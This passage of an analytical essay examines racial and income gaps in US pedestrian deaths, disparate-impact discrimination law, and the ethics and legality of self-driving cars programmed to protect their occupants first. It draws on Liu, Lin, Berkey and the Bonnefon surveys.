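Age matters less than race or income in these figures. People over 65 are 18 percent of the population and 23 percent of the pedestrians killed. *Motor Vehicle Traffic-Related Pedestrian Deaths*, which covers 2001 to 2010, reports that older adults walk fewer miles than younger ones but are more likely to die when a vehicle hits them. The federal data on disability are close to useless because they group people using wheelchairs and other mobility aids with people on skateboards. An Oregon report, *Understanding Pedestrian Injuries and Social Equity*, did find that disability was among the neighborhood characteristics associated with pedestrian injury, along with race, income and limited English.

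### Deaths per resident and deaths per mile

All the rates so far are deaths per resident. They measure the burden of deaths on a group, but they don't show whether a high rate comes from walking a lot or from walking in dangerous places. Suppose two towns have 100,000 residents each. In the first, everyone walks 100 miles a year and four people die. In the second, everyone walks 50 miles and two die. The first town has twice the deaths per resident, but a mile on foot is equally dangerous in both.

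To compare danger per mile, researchers need to know how far people walk. Jackson and colleagues note that the United States has no good national count of miles walked like the one it has for miles driven. In *Disparities in Activity and Traffic Fatalities by Race/Ethnicity*, Raifman and Choma (2022) instead used a 2017 federal survey in which households kept diaries of their trips. They divided average yearly deaths from 2016 to 2018 by the miles each racial or ethnic group had traveled.

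For every 100 million miles walked, 40.9 Black Americans and 18.8 White Americans died, a ratio of 2.2. Black Americans also walked slightly less, about 72 miles a year per person compared with 82. Multiplying miles by risk gives a ratio per resident of about 1.9, so adjusting for distance walked doesn't shrink the racial gap and, if anything, widens it. The widening could be due to survey error, since the margins of error for the two walking distances overlap, but the gap itself is far too large to be explained that way.

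The federal report *Evaluating disparities in traffic fatalities by race, ethnicity, and income* (Glassbrenner, Herbert and colleagues, 2022) also put the Black death rate per mile walked at about twice the White rate, and the Native rate at about five times the White rate. The choice of measure matters more for Hispanic Americans. Their death rate per resident is a little below the national average, but Raifman and Choma found that their death rate per mile walked in large urban areas was 1.7 times the White rate.

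A mile is still a crude unit, because a mile through a park counts the same as one along a six-lane road at night. Raifman and Choma were able to separate out walking in the dark, where they found a wider gap. Black Americans walked about 7.5 miles a year in the dark and White Americans about 12, but Black Americans died at 3.4 times the rate per mile. Raifman and Choma compared races, not incomes, so we can't tell from their result how much of the income gradient would remain after the same adjustment.

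### Being hit and dying of it

A death rate per mile combines the chance of being hit with the chance of dying from it. Gibbons, Appleyard and colleagues studied only the chance of dying once hit in *Urban Demographic Shift of Pedestrian and Bicyclist Collisions, Equity, and Police Enforcement* (2024). They examined which of about 135,000 police-reported pedestrian collisions in California killed the pedestrian. They scored each neighborhood's status by its rents, home values, incomes and share of college graduates.

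In higher-status neighborhoods, a smaller share of collisions was fatal. Each step up the neighborhood status scale lowered the odds of death by 23 percent for White pedestrians, 19 percent for Hispanic pedestrians and 10 percent for Black pedestrians, with no significant effect for Asian pedestrians. Gibbons and colleagues conclude that living in a higher-status neighborhood protects White people more.

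But White pedestrians started from a worse position. Overall, 7.7 percent of the collisions involving them were fatal, compared with 6.1 percent for Black pedestrians. The White pedestrians were older on average, and more of them were in rural areas, which may explain some of the difference. Whatever the reason, the study gives no support to the idea that Black Californians are more likely to die once a car has hit them. If the national ratio per mile held in California, drivers there would have to be hitting Black pedestrians nearly three times as often per mile as White ones. (Police reports miss some minor collisions, and perhaps more of them in some neighborhoods than in others, so this is only a rough inference.)

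The study's abstract also lists missing infrastructure as a key reason for the higher collision rates in poor and non-White neighborhoods. That conclusion comes from earlier research, which the study summarizes but doesn't test. Its pedestrian calculation included no measure of sidewalks.

### What money buys

Roughly nine in ten American households have at least one vehicle, so riding in a car is not limited to the rich. The households without one tend to be poor and their members walk more, so premise 3 is plainly true for them. For everyone else, money mostly affects which car they ride in. The average price of a new car in the United States passed $50,000 in September 2025, according to the car-pricing company Kelley Blue Book. Gibbons and colleagues, citing earlier studies, note that lower-income households more often own older cars or cars in need of repair.

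This weakens premise 3 for old safety rules and strengthens it for new ones. A nine-year-old sedan already has the stronger roof that regulators ordered in 2009, and someone with a modest wage can buy it used. The new-car buyer pays more to get protection a decade sooner, and by the time that protection reaches the used lot, new cars have something newer that used-car buyers must wait for.

Being inside a vehicle does not protect everyone equally. Raifman and Choma found that Black Americans died at 1.8 times the White rate per mile traveled in a car or light truck. Older cars might be part of the reason, but so might faster roads or slower ambulances, and the study didn't look at the vehicles.

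A vehicle's price is also a poor proxy for its owner's income. People borrow to buy pickups, firms buy them for their crews, and some wealthy people keep a small old hatchback for 20 years. A proper test of premise 3 would match the owner's income to the vehicle and the victim in each crash. Smart Growth America, Raifman and Choma, and Gibbons and colleagues did not attempt this, and they provide almost no information about the drivers, though they provide a good deal about who gets hurt.

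The same problem arises with robotaxis, self-driving cars that carry paying passengers. Obi, an app that compares ride prices, found in spring 2025 that a Waymo ride in San Francisco cost $20.43 on average, compared with $15.58 for Uber and $14.44 for Lyft. Higher fares suggest richer riders, but they aren't direct evidence of who rides, and prices in a new market can change quickly. Taking a robotaxi also requires much less money up front than buying a new car. If fares fall far enough, people who will never own a car could ride in the best-protected seat on the road, and premise 3 would be false for robotaxis.

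### People who are on both sides

A low-paid builder who drives a large pickup to work counts against any version of the claim that assumes users are rich. The truck's tall hood and thick pillars make him dangerous to anyone who crosses in front of him, but when he gets out to repair a highway, he is at risk from other vehicles. Jackson and colleagues note that official statistics class construction workers, tow truck drivers and motorists who have left a broken-down car as pedestrians when a vehicle kills them on the road. Interstates and other freeways account for about 17 percent of American pedestrian deaths, and many of these victims had presumably arrived by vehicle.

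A rich woman crossing the street is as vulnerable to being hit by a car as anyone else, but she has more choice about which street she crosses. In *Social vulnerability*, a review of research on pedestrian risk in poorer and minority communities, Dumbaugh and Stiles (2025) conclude that affluent people walk mainly for leisure and can go elsewhere or stay home if a road feels unsafe. Poorer people walk mainly to get to work, shops and other places they need to reach.

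When a new truck hits a poor family in an old sedan, the family is inside one machine and outside another. Their own seat belts and airbags protect them, but the truck's weight harms them. Pedestrian statistics leave out this case, even though it fits Berkey's argument best.

A robotaxi passenger who owns no car is protected as an occupant during her 15-minute ride, but for the rest of the day she is one of the people outside whom robotaxis must avoid.

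Since nearly everyone is sometimes in a car and sometimes on foot, the claim has to be about how people divide their time between the two. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a rule prevents 2 deaths for every billion hours people spend in cars and causes 6 for every billion hours they spend walking. An hour of walking then cancels the benefit of three hours in a car. The rule lowers the overall risk for someone who drives 300 hours a year and walks 50, but raises it for someone who walks 150 hours and never rides in a car.

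In Raifman and Choma's survey, White Americans traveled about 130 miles by car or light truck for every mile on foot, Hispanic Americans 120, Black Americans just under 100 and Asian Americans about 75. At ordinary speeds, even 75 to 1 means several hours in a car for each hour on foot, so the average member of each group would gain under the invented rule, though not equally. People who seldom ride in cars would clearly lose, but an average for a whole racial group doesn't show this. Considering time alone, premise 4 therefore describes people without cars better than it describes any racial group.

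However, time spent outside a car explains only part of the racial differences in pedestrian deaths. Asian Americans spend the largest share of their miles on foot and have the lowest pedestrian death rate. An hour outside is far more dangerous for some people than for others, and premise 4 depends on that difference if it is a claim about race.

### Walking, roads, drivers

The per-mile figures show that more walking can't explain the racial gap. Dumbaugh and Stiles reach the same conclusion for poor and minority communities generally. They report that lower-income areas average three times as many pedestrian deaths per resident as affluent ones, and that the literature does not support greater exposure or drunken walking as the explanation. They give more weight to why people walk, since a person who has to reach a bus stop can't avoid the road it is on.

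Road conditions may help explain which pedestrians are killed. In 2024, 63 percent of the pedestrians killed on roads of a known type were on arterials, busy through roads often lined with shops and bus stops. Of all pedestrians killed, 62 percent died where there was no sidewalk. These figures don't show that poor or Black people live nearer such roads, but Roll and McNeil (2022), in *Race and Income Disparities in Pedestrian Injuries*, found more pedestrian injuries where incomes were lower and more residents were people of color. They suggest that income and race may be proxies for traffic and deficient streets. Sanders and Schneider, in *An exploration of pedestrian fatalities by race in the United States*, examined deaths from 2012 to 2017 and connect the racial pattern to road design. They also found that Black and Native victims were more likely than White victims to have died in darkness,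 which bad lighting on their streets could explain.

The California data support this explanation less well. If busy roads were the main reason drivers hit Black pedestrians more often, a larger share of those collisions should have happened on major arterials. The shares were almost equal, at 19.8 percent for Black pedestrians and 18.8 percent for White ones, and the average speed limit was slightly lower where drivers hit Black pedestrians. "Major arterial" is a broad category that may hide big differences in lighting, crossings and traffic, but I would still expect a difference of more than one percentage point if road type explained most of the gap.

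Gibbons and colleagues suggest that drivers might also treat people differently, and cite two field experiments. In Portland, Oregon, Goddard, Kahn and Adkins (2015) had Black and White men in similar clothes step up to the same marked crosswalk. The Black men waited about a third longer, and about twice as many cars passed them before one stopped. Coughenour and colleagues (2020) watched 461 cars in the Las Vegas area. Drivers stopped for White pedestrians 31 percent of the time and for others 25 percent, a difference that chance could produce. The car's value was a better predictor, with each additional $1,000 lowering the odds of stopping by about 3 percent.

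The second finding bears more directly on the claim about money than the death statistics do, although it concerns how people in expensive cars behave, not a safety rule. Both experiments used only a handful of pedestrians, so a quirk of one person's walk or posture could have affected the results. Also, a driver who fails to stop usually just makes the pedestrian wait. Three quarters of pedestrian deaths happen away from intersections, and about as many happen in the dark, when a driver may not be able to tell a pedestrian's race before it is too late to stop. If bias in yielding caused most of the racial gap in deaths, the gap should shrink at night, but Raifman and Choma found that it grows.

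The third possibility is that more dangerous vehicles are driven where poor and Black people walk. Of the pedestrians killed in 2024 by a vehicle of known type, light trucks killed 50.4 percent and cars killed 40.6 percent, but these national totals don't show whether trucks were more common in poor neighborhoods. Poorer areas may even have fewer of the newest and tallest trucks, and more old cars with worn brakes and no automatic braking.

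Britain is a useful comparison because large pickups have never been common there. *Deaths from injury in children and employment status in family* (Edwards and colleagues, 2006) found that in England and Wales from 2001 to 2003, children whose parents had never worked or were long-term unemployed died as pedestrians at about 20 times the rate of children whose parents held senior managerial or professional jobs. This ratio compares families at the two extremes, so it isn't directly comparable with the American figures for neighborhoods, but it shows that a country can have a huge class gap in pedestrian deaths without American trucks. Cova and colleagues report that total pedestrian deaths fell by 10 percent in the United Kingdom, 20 percent in Germany and 30 percent in Japan between 2014 and 2024, while they rose 45 percent in the United States.

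### Which explanation the argument needs

The claim that protective vehicle design *created* the gap depends on the third explanation, and there is little evidence for it. Premise 4 requires only a weaker claim. A design that makes collisions deadlier multiplies the risk people already face, so it does the most damage where that risk is highest, even if bad roads caused the high risk.

The 2024 edition gives rates of 4.90 deaths per 100,000 residents in areas with incomes of $15,000 to $24,900 and 1.07 in areas above $100,000. If a new design raised both rates by 5 percent, it would kill about 25 more people a year for every 10 million residents of the poorer areas and about 5 more for every 10 million in the richer ones. The ratio between the rates would not change, so someone looking only at the ratio would conclude that the design was neutral between rich and poor, even though it caused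 almost five times as many additional deaths per resident in the poorer areas.

This arithmetic assumes that the new vehicles are equally common in both places. If most of them are driven in well-off suburbs, more of the extra deaths will occur there, among the buyers' own neighbors. About half of pedestrian injuries happen within a mile or so of the victim's home, according to research that Gibbons and colleagues cite. To know whose risk a new truck increases, we would also need to know how far from the driver's home these injuries happen.

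## When a neutral rule counts as discrimination

A design can add the most risk for the people already most at risk without breaking any discrimination law. Whether it is unlawful depends largely on the kind of discrimination. A commentary from the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET) distinguishes direct, indirect and structural discrimination.

Direct discrimination means deliberately treating people worse because of their race, sex or a similar trait. The commentary's example is the "No Blacks, No Irish" sign in British pubs and hotels, though the authenticity of such signs is disputed. Indirect discrimination, or disparate impact, occurs when a rule that seems neutral puts such a group at a disadvantage. For example, a hair salon that requires all its stylists to show their hair to customers shuts out Muslim women who cover theirs. Structural discrimination is the same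 effect across a whole system. A stylist shut out of one salon can work at another, but if every salon has the rule, she has to leave the trade.

### The legal test

The American test comes from *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), a case about a power plant in North Carolina. Duke Power required a high school diploma or a passing score on intelligence tests for certain jobs there, though neither requirement measured whether a person could learn a particular job. In 1960, 34 percent of the state's White men had finished high school, compared with 12 percent of its Black men. The Supreme Court ruled for the Black workers, even though the lower courts had found no intent to discriminate. Chief Justice Warren Burger wrote that Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which bans discrimination in employment, also covers practices that are "fair in form but discriminatory in operation." An employer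 could defend such a practice only by showing business necessity.

Congress wrote the doctrine into Title VII in 1991. A case now goes through four steps.

1. The worker identifies a facially neutral rule that the employer applies.
2. The worker shows that the rule burdens a protected group, such as one race or sex, more heavily than others.
3. The employer must show that the rule is related to the job and consistent with business necessity.
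4. Even if the employer succeeds, the worker can win by pointing to a less harmful alternative that would serve the employer's purpose and that the employer refuses to adopt.

Britain's Equality Act 2010 has a similar test. The claimant must show that a rule puts people who share a protected characteristic, the claimant included, at a particular disadvantage. The defendant must then show that the rule is a proportionate means of achieving a legitimate aim. To decide whether it is proportionate, judges consider alternatives and can weigh the rule's harms against its benefits. A salon that wants to advertise its styling has a legitimate aim, but it would have to show that uncovered hair helps the business enough to justify turning away a stylist who covers their hair.

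Gail Heriot, in *Title VII Disparate Impact Liability Makes Almost Everything Presumptively Illegal*, objects that nearly every job requirement has a disparate impact on some group. The same is probably true of traffic rules, since speed limits, crosswalks and bumper heights all affect old and young people differently. If burdening one group more than another were enough to invalidate a rule, hardly any traffic rule would be valid. Disparate impact doctrine is therefore workable only if courts seriously consider the justification for a rule and the alternatives to it.

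### American enforcement since 2025

The federal government has largely stopped enforcing the disparate-impact doctrine. In April 2025 President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14281, *Restoring Equality of Opportunity and Meritocracy* (2025). He made it national policy to eliminate disparate-impact liability "to the maximum degree possible" and told agencies to give such cases low priority. He argued that the doctrine creates a "near insurmountable presumption" of discrimination wherever groups fare differently, and so pushes employers to balance their workforce by race.

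That overstates the law, because an employer can defend a rule by showing that the job requires it. But the worry about pressure has some basis, since an employer that doubts it can prove business necessity may find it cheaper to even out its numbers than to go to court.

In June 2026 the Justice Department advised the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, that the commission's disparate-impact guidelines were unconstitutional. According to the department's *Justice Department Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution*, an employer need only show that a practice is reasonable, useful or helps serve a valid business purpose, which is much easier to prove than necessity. In an abstract quoted in Legal Theory Blog's *Kim & Johnson on the Constitutionality of Disparate Impact* (2026), the law professors Pauline Kim and Olatunde Johnson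 reply that the opinion misdescribes how the standard of proof works.

Zheliabovskii (2026) reports in *DOJ Opinion Calls Disparate Impact Theory Unconstitutional* that the opinion did not change Title VII and that workers can still bring their own disparate-impact suits. In *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* (2026), former EEOC chair Charlotte Burrows argues that traditional civil rights law is one of the few existing tools against automated hiring systems that reject qualified people for reasons nobody can explain.

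People harmed by transport decisions are in a weaker legal position than workers. Title VI of the same act bans discrimination by race, color or national origin in programs that receive federal money, such as state highway departments and bus systems. The Department of Justice (2025) removed disparate impact from its Title VI regulations in December 2025, and the Department of Transportation (2026) did the same on June 11, 2026. Private citizens can't bring disparate impact claims themselves, because the Supreme Court held in *Alexander v. Sandoval* (2001) that they may sue under Title VI only over intentional discrimination.

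Laurel Paget-Seekins of the advocacy group Public Advocates says an agency's choices about fares and bus routes can seem neutral and still do great harm to people of color. In Lassen News' *U.S. Department of Transportation stops asking who gets left behind*, she argues that nobody will be able to challenge that harm without disparate-impact analysis.

### Testing "protect the occupants first"

The woman crossing the street at dusk would have had trouble bringing a claim even before 2025. The instruction to protect the occupants is neutral on its face, but employment law would not cover her because she is not the carmaker's employee, and the other main federal disparate-impact laws deal with housing and credit. Title VI might have covered a transit agency that bought self-driving shuttles with a federal grant, but it would not usually cover a company that simply sells cars.

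If Congress filled this gap with a vehicle law that copied the four steps, she would have to show a heavier burden on a protected group. The instruction separates people inside the car from people outside it, but pedestrians are not a protected group, and the poor usually aren't either. In a 1973 case about school funding in Texas, the Supreme Court declined to give poor people the special constitutional protection it gives racial groups. The Equality Act's list of protected characteristics also omits wealth. The part of the argument about who can afford the machine therefore has almost no legal force, and her case would depend on race, age or disability.

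A racial disparity might in principle be enough to support a discrimination claim. Black Americans die at about twice the rate of White Americans per mile walked, so software that raised everyone's risk by the same percentage would add about twice as many deaths per mile among them. But a plaintiff would have to prove that the software caused the extra deaths, and self-driving cars have killed too few pedestrians to reveal any racial pattern.

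The company would answer that its policy protects passengers' lives. If a policy only has to be useful, as the Justice Department now argues for employers, the company would win easily. A British judge applying a proportionality test might distinguish between cases. Risking a pedestrian's life to spare a passenger a bruise looks disproportionate, while risking one life to save another is harder to judge.

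Whether a less harmful alternative exists depends on how the court describes the company's purpose. If the purpose is to protect passengers, even-handed programming serves it less well, because when the software can't protect both the passenger and someone else, it would sometimes let the passenger be harmed. If the purpose is to make the road safer, even-handed programming may serve it better. The question is easier when better brakes or sensors would protect both people, because these would cost passengers money without making them less safe.

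### Why impact does not prove intent

The Constitution's guarantee of equal protection binds governments, so it would not apply to a private company's programming. It could apply if a public authority required cars to put their occupants first, but the woman would have to prove that officials meant to discriminate. In *Arlington Heights v. Metropolitan Housing Development Corp.* (1977), a Chicago suburb refused to rezone land for racially integrated housing. The Supreme Court held that a heavier burden on Black residents did not violate equal protection without proof of a discriminatory purpose. Judges may treat the burden as evidence of that purpose, along with the history of the decision and any departures from normal procedure. But officials who adopt a rule for other reasons have not discriminated in the constitutional sense, even if they foresaw that it would hurt one group more.

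*Memphis v. Greene* (1981) is closer to the subject because it was about traffic. Memphis had decided to close one end of a street that ran through a White neighborhood, at its border with a mostly Black area. The Black residents who sued relied on the Thirteenth Amendment and an 1866 law on property rights, not on equal protection. The Supreme Court ruled against them. It accepted that the city wanted to protect the neighborhood's safety and quiet, and the majority thought a longer drive was a small burden. A rule that led to deaths would impose a far heavier one. Still, the city had protected people inside the neighborhood while burdening people outside it, and the racial pattern did not make that unlawful.

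Hin-Yan Liu, a legal scholar at the University of Copenhagen, cites both cases in *Three Types of Structural Discrimination Introduced by Autonomous Vehicles* (2018). He warns that the intent requirement could shield AI decisions from discrimination claims, because software does not intend anything. His warning seems too pessimistic for software that people write to a specification. A court could ask what the engineers and managers wanted when they chose the car's priorities, just as it asks what city council members wanted. Intent would be harder to prove if the preference emerged from training and nobody had noticed it.

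The Supreme Court may soon change how a policy's impact bears on proof of intent. In October 2026 it agreed to hear a challenge to admissions at four selective middle schools in Maryland. Parents say officials designed a race-neutral policy to reduce the number of Asian American students. Lower courts dismissed the case because those students were still not underrepresented relative to their share of applicants. According to ABC News' *Supreme Court to hear case on race in middle school admissions* (2026), the justices will decide whether people challenging a neutral policy must show disproportionate harm to prove intent. A win for the parents would help people who have evidence of a bad motive, but it would not obviously help a pedestrian whose only evidence is the harm.

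International law is worded more broadly. Article 26 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights bans discrimination on "any ground such as" race, sex, property or other status. Liu doubts that this would help people without self-driving cars, because access to a car is hardly an innate or immutable trait. But property is not innate either, and it is on the treaty's list, so a claim about wealth may have a better chance under Article 26 than Liu suggests.

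### Liu's three types

Liu's main argument is that self-driving cars could produce structural discrimination that the law would fail to recognize. He traces the problem to how people frame the ethics of crashes. In the classic trolley problem, a bystander with nothing to gain decides whether to divert a runaway trolley from several people toward one. When writers replace the trolley with a self-driving car, the choice passes to the manufacturer, who wants to please customers, or to the occupant, who wants to survive. The question can then shift from how to do the least harm to which pedestrian it would be safest for the passenger to hit. Patrick Lin, a philosopher Liu draws on, points out that protecting occupants could justify hitting the lightest object available, which would often be a child. Liu's remedy is to include the views of pedestrians and others outside the car, the equivalent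 of asking the people on the trolley tracks.

Liu then considers a whole fleet rather than a single crash. Human drivers react in different ways, often without time to think. Cars that run the same software will make the same choice whenever the same situation arises, so a small preference in the code can repeatedly burden one kind of person. Learning systems with similar goals may settle on similar behavior even if different manufacturers built them and the cars don't communicate.

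In the 1920s the growing car industry promoted laws against jaywalking, which gave cars priority on streets that people had used freely. Liu expects cities to rebuild streets around self-driving cars, and perhaps to ban people from some of them, as Copenhagen keeps people off the tracks of its driverless metro. People who couldn't afford the cars would lose access to public space, including places where they might protest. Rebuilt streets would also be harder to change back than a fleet's behavior, because a company can update its software but a city would have to rebuild the crosswalks it had removed.

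One of Liu's examples is the story that the planner Robert Moses built low bridges over Long Island's parkways to keep out buses, and with them poor and Black New Yorkers. Some historians doubt it, partly because the parkways did not allow buses anyway. The jaywalking laws are better evidence, and they don't depend on anyone's secret motive.

### The motorcyclist with the helmet

Lin imagines a self-driving car that must hit one of two motorcyclists, only one of whom is wearing a helmet. A car programmed to do the least harm would hit the rider with the helmet, because that rider is more likely to survive.

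Suppose, with invented numbers, that 40 percent of riders with helmets and 60 percent of riders without them die when a car hits them. In 100 crashes where a car must hit either a rider with a helmet or one without, a car that chose at random would hit 50 of each, killing 20 with helmets and 30 without. A car that always hit the rider with the helmet would kill 40 people instead of 50. It would save ten lives overall, but twice as many helmet wearers would die, and the riders who hadn't taken the precaution of wearing one would never be hit.

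Taking the helmet off would still be foolish, since it helps in every ordinary crash and a forced choice between two riders would be extremely rare. The complaint is that the software unfairly makes careful people bear the danger because they were careful. Brian Berkey expects least-harm programming to spread risk evenly because hardly anyone knows which position they will be in, but a rider who always wears a helmet does know.

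The same software might also steer toward a sturdy new SUV and away from an old hatchback, because the people in the SUV would be more likely to survive. The burden would then fall on people who had paid for protection. Liu's point about fleets supports the word "systematically", because identical software can create a lasting pattern, but it doesn't establish that the pattern favors the rich.

### From single choices to a pattern

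Liu argues that individually defensible choices can add up to discrimination. His example, again from Lin, is a car that must hit either an eight-year-old girl or an 80-year-old woman. A driver who spared the girl could give respectable reasons, but if every car made the same choice, old women would face a higher risk everywhere.

Many defensible choices can add up to a wrong when each choice was close to a tie. A referee who gives every doubtful call to the home team can defend each one, because it could have gone either way. The visiting teams still have a good complaint at the end of the season, because nothing about the individual calls justified settling them all for the home team.

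But some good reasons remain good however often they are applied. A hospital that always treats the sickest patient first makes healthier patients wait every time, and few people would call the overall result unjust. The helmet rule falls somewhere between the hospital and the referee, because it does save lives but always by harming the same group. In the invented example, ten more people would die if cars avoided this pattern by choosing at random. Liu suggests adding some randomness but doubts it would solve the underlying problem.

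*Griggs* shows that American law already recognizes harm from a pattern of decisions, at least in employment. Each time Duke Power turned someone away, it could point to a missing diploma or a failed test. The Court could see that the requirements were unlawful only by looking at whom they excluded and asking whether the job needed them. Liu's statement that cumulative effects go unrecognized is therefore too strong, though it describes the law on crashes fairly well.

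The IEET commentary instead challenges Liu's unverified assumption that human drivers now make such varied choices that no group bears a steady burden. Drivers may share an instinct to save themselves. If they do, people outside cars already bear a steady burden, and software would merely put that preference in writing, where it would at least be easier to find and correct.

### The immunity device

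Liu's most extreme case is a device, which could be a phone, that signals self-driving cars to steer away from whoever carries it. Carmakers might at first give it only to a few people whom society especially wants to protect, such as great scientists. But they would soon be tempted to sell it, perhaps through loyalty programs, and insurers might market it too.

The device shifts the danger to other people instead of removing it. Suppose a car is certain to hit one of ten people at a crossing, each with a 10 percent chance of being hit. If one buys immunity, the risk to each of the other nine rises to about 11 percent. If five buy it, the risk to each of the others is 20 percent, and if nine buy it, the car is certain to hit the tenth. If all ten buy it, each has paid for the device but still faces a 10 percent risk.

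Liu suggests that companies would have to rank people to keep selling protection, so that a car spared whoever ranked higher. They might then skip the comparisons and have the car aim at the person with the lowest rank. Low-ranked people might begin to avoid streets where the cars drive. A government could also use the ranks to reward and punish people, giving criminals a higher chance of dying in a crash.

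This rule would openly favor people who buy the device, but American discrimination law might not forbid it, because people of any race could buy one. Other laws probably would forbid it, since a company that sold the device would be agreeing in advance to direct cars at people who hadn't paid.

### Buying safety is ordinary

One reply is that people already buy safety legally when they pay for bodyguards, better locks and cars with more airbags. If a rich person may hire a guard, it is not obvious why she should be barred from buying a car that protects her ahead of other people.

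Liu answers that a private security guard can protect his client without making her neighbor less safe, whereas a car that has to hit one of two people can spare one only by hitting the other. The IEET commentary makes the same contrast with health insurance, where a rich person's higher premium may even help pay for a poorer person's care.

The contrast is real but less clear-cut than Liu suggests. A visible lock on a steering wheel may send the thief to the next car, while a hidden tracking device can protect the whole street because thieves don't know which cars have one. Ian Ayres and Steven Levitt found in a 1998 study that hidden trackers reduced car theft generally. Bought protection can therefore help other people, hurt them or have no effect on them, depending on how it works.

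People can also push danger onto others without a forced choice. The buyer of a heavy pickup pays for weight that endangers people in other cars, and this is lawful almost everywhere. The immunity device seems worse because it selects a victim when the crash happens, while the pickup only raises the risk to strangers. But if the wrong is moving danger onto people who haven't agreed to it, a legislature that banned the device would have to explain why it still allowed the truck.

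## Whether a self-driving car may put its passengers first

Driving software could settle in advance whom a car protects in a crash, and in October 2016 Mercedes-Benz seemed to say that its cars would protect their passengers. Christoph von Hugo, who managed driver assistance and active safety at the company, told a reporter at the Paris motor show that if a car can be sure of preventing only one death, preventing that death comes first. "Save the one in the car," he said. The reporter's article, *Save the driver, says Benz* (Taylor, 2016), also gives his reason. The software could sacrifice the car to spare people outside, but in a complicated crash nobody knows what happens to those people afterward, so "you save the ones you know you can save."

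Mercedes's parent company, Daimler, soon disowned the remark. In a statement reprinted in Jalopnik's *Now Mercedes Says Its Driverless Cars Won't Run Over Pedestrians*, it denied having decided to favor occupants and said that neither programmers nor automated systems may weigh the value of human lives. It said that choosing one person over another would be illegal in Germany. Daimler also said that the press had misquoted von Hugo. *Car and Driver*, which had also run the interview, told Jalopnik that nobody had notified it of an error. Morris (2016) added the company's denial to his story, *Mercedes-Benz’s Self-Driving Cars Would Choose Passenger Lives Over Bystanders*, on October 20.

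The remark is weak evidence of an actual policy. The statement that Mercedes would program its cars to save their passengers is Taylor's, not a quotation. Von Hugo was talking about a car that is sure of saving only one life, and he added that 99 percent of the engineering work aimed to keep cars out of such situations. Still, he gave a reason for putting passengers first that deserves an answer, and many people seem to share his instinct.

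### What people approve of and what they would buy

A few months earlier, *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles* (Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan, 2016) had reported six online surveys of 1,928 Americans in total. In the first, 76 percent thought it more moral for a car to sacrifice its one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians. On a scale from 0 (protecting the passenger at all costs) to 100 (minimizing deaths), the median answer was 85 for how respondents thought cars should behave and 70 for how they thought cars would behave.

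The second survey varied the number of pedestrians. Only 23 percent approved of sacrificing the passenger to save one pedestrian, and approval rose with the number saved. Von Hugo was talking about a single death, and in that case most respondents would have agreed with him. Few of them would be likely to approve of sacrificing a car's only passenger to save the woman crossing the street at dusk.

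People were more protective of themselves when asked what they would buy. In the third survey, respondents imagined riding with a coworker or a family member. When imagining a family member, they rated their likelihood of buying a car that protected its passengers at a median of 50 out of 100, and one that would sacrifice them to save more people at 19. In the fourth survey, respondents divided 100 points among several kinds of programming. A car that would kill its passenger to save ten people got a median of 50 points for morality and 50 as a car for others to have, but only 33 as a car to buy.

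In the last survey by Bonnefon and colleagues, the median likelihood of buying a self-driving car was 59 without a government rule requiring it to sacrifice its passengers to minimize deaths, and 21 with one. They call this a social dilemma, because people think everyone would be better off if all cars minimized deaths, yet each person has a reason to ride in one that doesn't.

On the Moral Machine, a website where people around the world made about 40 million choices about which crash victims to save, participants strongly preferred saving more lives but only slightly preferred saving pedestrians over passengers (Awad and colleagues, 2018). Huang, Greene and Bazerman (2019) found that people were more likely to support saving the greater number after imagining that they had an equal chance of being anyone in the crash. Bigman and Gray (2020) objected that the Moral Machine forced people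 to choose between victims by traits such as age and sex. When they added the option of treating everyone equally, most people chose it.

The answers about buying are less trustworthy than the answers about morality. Someone who has just read about a car killing her relative will probably report little interest in buying it, even if she might buy it in a showroom after hearing how rarely this could happen. The respondents were paid 25 cents, did not represent the whole country, and in 2015 had almost certainly never ridden in a driverless car. Bonnefon and colleagues warned that the reluctance to buy might not last.

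### The passengers are the people the car can save

Von Hugo's reason can be written as an argument.

1. When a car can't save everyone, it should prevent the deaths it is surest of preventing.
2. It is surer of saving its passengers than of saving anyone outside.

Therefore it should put its passengers first.

The second premise has some merit, because the car has data on its own seat belts, airbags and frame but can't predict whether a pedestrian will jump clear or freeze. Borenstein and colleagues worry that a company favoring the people it has the most data on may keep improving their protection and neglect everyone else's, which would leave the gap in knowledge as wide as before.

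The first premise is the weaker one, because a smaller chance of saving many people can be worth more than near certainty of saving one. Berkey imagines a bus that has swerved into a self-driving car's lane on a cliffside road. If the car holds its lane, the bus driver will almost certainly swerve back, with a 90 percent chance of going over the cliff and killing all 31 people aboard. If the car drives into the cliff wall instead, its one passenger has a 10 percent risk of death and a substantial risk of serious injury, but the bus has a 99 percent chance of continuing safely. Holding the lane therefore results in about 28 expected deaths, compared with fewer than one if the car hits the wall. Even if the car can be surer of its passenger's survival by holding its lane, that is a poor reason to hold it.

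A car that weighted each possible harm by its probability would already account for uncertainty. It would give a passenger more protection only when it could do more for the passenger. In a slow crash it would often favor the pedestrian, because a belted passenger will usually survive hitting a wall at 20 miles an hour. Uncertainty is therefore a reason to estimate carefully, but it doesn't justify giving the passenger's life more weight.

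### A duty to the customer

Another argument, based on loyalty, is that a company owes its customers more than it owes strangers, and that anyone with a special duty to one person should put that person first in a conflict. Lawyers and doctors do this for their clients and patients. A lawyer could not represent her client well if she gave equal weight to the other side's interests.

But professional loyalty has limits. A bodyguard's duty allows him to step in front of his client or rescue her before a stranger, but not to pull a bystander into the line of fire to shield her. Favoring a car's passengers is usually harder to justify than a rescuer's choice of whom to save when he can't reach everyone, because the car itself threatens the pedestrian.

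American law has long recognized that manufacturers have duties to people who didn't buy their products. In *Elmore v. American Motors Corp.* (1969), a car with an allegedly defective drive shaft crossed the road and hit another vehicle. The California Supreme Court held that the people in the other vehicle could sue the manufacturer just as a buyer could. It thought bystanders deserved, if anything, more protection than buyers, because buyers can at least inspect a product and choose a reputable maker.

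Defenders can reply that carmakers already put customers first by selling large SUVs, and few people call that a violation of duty. Berkey accepts the comparison and concludes that the SUVs are troubling too. He suspects that people overlook this because making most products, such as toasters, safer for the buyer doesn't endanger anyone else. Shoppers and companies apply the same attitude to vehicles, where it is sometimes wrong.

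### Buyers will refuse anything else

The most practical defense of occupant priority is about saving lives, including the lives of pedestrians.

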